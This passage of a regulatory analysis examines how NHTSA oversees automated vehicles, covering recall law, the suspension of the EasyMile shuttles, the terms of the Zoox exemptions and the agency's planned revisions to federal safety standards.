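There is still no federal standard for how well an automated driving system drives, NHTSA explained in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary oversight program. A manufacturer can therefore put one in a certified vehicle without NHTSA's approval, as long as the system creates no unreasonable safety risk and the vehicle still complies with federal safety standards. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, does not need the kind of exemption the shuttles needed because its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, as Walford (2026) notes in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*.

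If a certified vehicle seems dangerous, federal recall law takes NHTSA through these steps:

1. NHTSA investigates, and can demand records from the company.
2. If it believes there is a defect, it can ask the manufacturer for a recall. Most manufacturers agree before NHTSA orders one.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA makes an initial decision, publishes it and lets the manufacturer respond with evidence and arguments.
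4. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.
5. The manufacturer can fight the order in court, where the government has to prove its case.

To force a recall, NHTSA must prove that the vehicle has a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Even then, a recall generally does not prohibit owners from driving the vehicle while they wait for the repair.

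In Columbus, this would have required NHTSA to argue that a shuttle was defective even though it had braked as EasyMile programmed it to. The evidence would have been one fall with no known cause and an earlier fall in Utah. NHTSA might eventually have won, since a design can be unsafe even when it works as intended, but it would have needed more than five days.

A dispute can move slowly when the maker has certified its own vehicle, as happened with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox builds a four-seat vehicle in the United States without a steering wheel or pedals, and certified it as meeting the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. In its later application for an exemption, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, but recognized that NHTSA thought they needed certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors. NHTSA closed the investigation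 only after granting the exemption in August 2025, on condition that Zoox cover or remove its statements of compliance. The investigation lasted 29 months, and some of the vehicles involved had been running on public roads.

NHTSA's authority over non-compliant vehicles also has gaps. Under section 591.5(j)(2)(ii), makers of certified vehicles can import test vehicles without a letter from NHTSA, and some have used their separate 2015 exception to test automated vehicles on public roads. If such a company had built a shuttle like the EZ10, it could have tested it without a letter that NHTSA could suspend.

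### The Safety Board's criticism

On February 25, 2020, the day NHTSA suspended the EasyMile shuttles, the National Transportation Safety Board accused NHTSA of waiting for problems with driving automation to occur instead of preventing them. The Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate vehicles. It made the accusation at a hearing on the fatal 2018 crash in California of a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

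NHTSA looked strict with 16 slow shuttles and lenient with a far larger number of fast cars on the same day. Much of the difference comes from the law, because Tesla had certified its cars and there was no permission for NHTSA to withdraw. But the law does not explain all of it, since NHTSA could have pressed harder with its investigations or started writing new standards.

NHTSA said in the 2025 proposal that most automated vehicles do not need its approval in advance, so it oversees them mainly once they are operating. It conceded that crash reports and the investigations that follow are "principally reactive". It also said that the data and methods needed for a standard on automated driving did not yet exist. That is a fair reason for not having a standard, but a weaker reason for not collecting the data sooner.

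NHTSA's current head, Jonathan Morrison, has since taken a view close to the Safety Board's. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said that he wants the agency to lead on new technology "rather than waiting for problems to occur."

### How detailed the permission became

NHTSA could use its permission letters to regulate matters that the safety standards do not cover, such as which streets a shuttle used. Smart Columbus reported that NHTSA had no fixed timeline for approving a route and that nearby childcare could affect the decision. Cities therefore had to choose stops and hire staff without knowing when, or whether, service could begin. The concern about childcare is understandable after Babcock Ranch, but no published rule specified how much it would count.

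NHTSA ran this system on a modest scale. NHTSA (2025) said in an April open letter that from 2016 through 2024 it had exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, an average of about 39 vehicles a year. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives totals through 2025 of more than 460 vehicles and 360 projects, still in 31 states. If NHTSA counted the same way both times, it exempted more than 110 vehicles in 2025, nearly three times the earlier average.

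### Extending the permission to American-built vehicles

Until 2025, a company could get this kind of exemption only for an imported vehicle, not for an identical one built in the United States. In the April 2025 letter, NHTSA said it would start accepting requests to use American-built vehicles for non-commercial research and demonstrations.

NHTSA did this without a change in the law or a new regulation. It reasoned that the current text of section 30114 does not mention where a vehicle comes from, and that the agency could decide requests one at a time without a regulation. A critic could reply that Congress first wrote the exemption for imports, and that the 1994 reorganization of the statute was not supposed to change its meaning.

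Earlier planned rules for domestic vehicles, which would have created a new Part 589, evidently never took effect. In July 2026 NHTSA said that its existing regulations under section 30114 covered only imports and that it was still developing a proposed rule for vehicles built in the United States.

NHTSA first used the expanded program in August 2025, which may be why its report to Congress dates the expansion to that month. NHTSA (2025) announced on August 6 that it had granted Zoox a demonstration exemption. The grant letter, which NHTSA (2025) has published with some passages blacked out, sets 28 conditions, several of which deal with problems that had come up with the shuttles.

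The Zoox letter sets age limits, which is notable after the dispute over schoolchildren at Babcock Ranch. It bars passengers under eight and requires anyone under 18 to ride with an adult. Zoox must also ask NHTSA before changing how it operates, and NHTSA tells it to read "change" broadly and allow at least 45 days for an answer. Under these terms, a company in Transdev's position would find it harder to say that it thought a new service was already covered.

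The letter also requires Zoox to report any injury to a passenger within one business day. Each month, Zoox must list every time a vehicle braked or accelerated at more than 0.5 g (about the rate assumed earlier for the Columbus stop), or at 95% of its maximum braking if that is lower. This kind of information would have been useful before the Columbus fall, because it could show NHTSA a pattern of hard stops before anyone falls. Every seat must have a belt, and a sign must tell riders to fasten it.

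Part 591 does not define a demonstration, but in the Zoox letter NHTSA allowed the company to carry the public as long as it earned no revenue from fares. The size of the service mattered less. Zoox had carried more than half a million people by July 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), but the service qualified as a demonstration because it was free.

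### The commercial exemption

To charge fares, Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555, which is harder to get. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists the four possible grounds:

- meeting a standard would cause a small manufacturer substantial economic hardship
- the exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires
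- it would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety
- the standard would keep a vehicle off the market although it is at least as safe overall as a compliant one

After taking public comments, NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Except in hardship cases, the exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

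Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, arguing that its vehicle would be equally safe overall. NHTSA asked for comments the following March in *Zoox* (2026). The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, supported the application. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told the Associated Press that there was "lots of glossy language" but no data to back Zoox's promises.

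NHTSA granted the two-year exemption effective July 31, 2026. It excuses the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors, brakes, window glass and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems outperformed the requirements it was excused from, but added, "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). Comparing the vehicle with a compliant one does not settle Kurdock's objection, because a compliant vehicle does not have to pass any federal test of automated driving either.

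Zoox's exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, more than ten times the number of imported automated vehicles that NHTSA exempted in the previous decade. It does not override state permit requirements, so although Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, it still needed permits from two California agencies before it could do so in San Francisco.

On July 30, NHTSA announced both the Zoox decision and an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. A Part 555 exemption normally covers only vehicles built after it takes effect. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the new rule lets the agency's head extend an exemption to vehicles built earlier. Zoox is an obvious candidate because it had a fleet of 105 vehicles that July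 and the demonstration exemption was due to expire on August 4.

### Can NHTSA still stop them quickly?

The 2025 Zoox letter gives NHTSA a power to suspend that Part 591 does not. NHTSA may "modify, suspend, or revoke" Zoox's permission at its discretion, including for a safety concern that arises while Zoox is following every condition. Under this clause, NHTSA would have clear authority to issue an order like the one after the Columbus fall.

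Part 555 gives NHTSA less freedom. NHTSA may end or change an exemption only if it no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or if the company got it with false or misleading information, and the agency must publish a notice. For Zoox, NHTSA has worked around these limits by splitting the permission in two. The exemption lets Zoox build and deploy the vehicles, while a separate "operational authorization", which NHTSA can update by letter, controls how they run. NHTSA said it modeled this on its special exemption program, which had covered the shuttles.

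The law firm Baker Donelson writes in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* that NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's authorization at its discretion. The firm also describes a "kill switch" condition, under which NHTSA can order all the vehicles to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk. The published text of the 2025 letter has no such condition, so the condition probably belongs to the commercial authorization.

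| | EasyMile and Transdev shuttles | Zoox demonstration, 2025 | Zoox commercial service, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public comment first | No | No | Yes |
| Vehicles covered | Those in each importer's letter | Those listed, with 50 running at once to begin with | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Human oversight | Safety operator on board | Remote assistants on duty | Remote operators, all in the United States |
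| Where it can run | Routes NHTSA approved | Listed areas, with speed limits | Areas in the authorization, with published maps |
| How NHTSA can stop it | Probably through the letters' conditions | Suspend or revoke at its discretion | Suspend the authorization, or end the exemption on two grounds |

NHTSA thus has at least as much power over Zoox's commercial service as it used against the shuttles. The public can also see more of how NHTSA uses that power, because the agency places operational authorizations in a public file.

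Recall law also still applies to exempted vehicles. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its whole fleet for a software update because the vehicles might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA had just told developers to keep their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA's other project could make much of this power unnecessary. In 2026 it proposed changing five standards, on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tire labels and brakes, so that vehicles without manual controls could meet them or would no longer have to. It plans further changes for controls, lights, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. NHTSA says that once it finishes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary."

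NHTSA has proposed or planned changes to seven of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, all except the one on window glass. The changes may not cover every detail that Zoox needs, but a later version of its robotaxi might well qualify for ordinary certification. The EZ10 might not, since its unusual seating also put it outside the standards.

A certified robotaxi would need no permission from NHTSA, so the agency could no longer set conditions on where the vehicle runs, in what weather and with what remote staff. NHTSA would also stop receiving monthly reports of hard braking, lose its power to suspend service at its discretion, and have to go back to looking for defects.

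There are good reasons to rewrite the standards. Zoox waited more than 11 months for a decision on its commercial exemption. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, applied for one for its Origin shuttle and never got it, according to InsideEVs. A wiper requirement serves no purpose in a vehicle with no driver looking through the windshield. The present rules are also uneven. NHTSA can set detailed operating conditions for a Zoox but not for a Waymo because the Zoox has no brake pedal, which is a poor reason to supervise it more closely when software drives both.

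NHTSA could also fix this unevenness by supervising Waymo more. The 2025 proposal would have introduced terms and regular reports for certified vehicles too, but only for companies that volunteered. The exemption conditions also fill a gap while no federal standard covers automated driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, complains that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. The 2025 letter required Zoox to report each vehicle's mileage to NHTSA every month.

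Vehicles like Zoox's could therefore leave the permission system before there is any federal test of how they drive if NHTSA changes its wiper and brake pedal rules before it sets performance requirements for automated driving. The rule changes are much further along. NHTSA began work on the performance requirements in March 2026, and Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The research group NHTSA is funding to help write them has a three-year program, which would run past that date if it started in summer 2026.

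### Would NHTSA hear about another fall?

For certified vehicles, NHTSA relies heavily on Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. The order did not exist at the time of the shuttle cases. NHTSA trimmed it in June 2025 and received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems over the rest of that year. Between then and July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

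This order probably does not require a company to report a fall like the one in Columbus. The order covers crashes, and a passenger who falls when a shuttle brakes on a clear road has not been in a crash in the ordinary sense. In the Zoox letter, NHTSA listed passenger injuries separately from crashes and told Zoox that these reports were distinct from those the order requires. This suggests that the order does not cover all passenger injuries.

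If a certified shuttle threw a rider out of her seat, NHTSA might have to learn of it from the press, local authorities, or a company that chose to report it, which is how it learned of automation crashes before the order.
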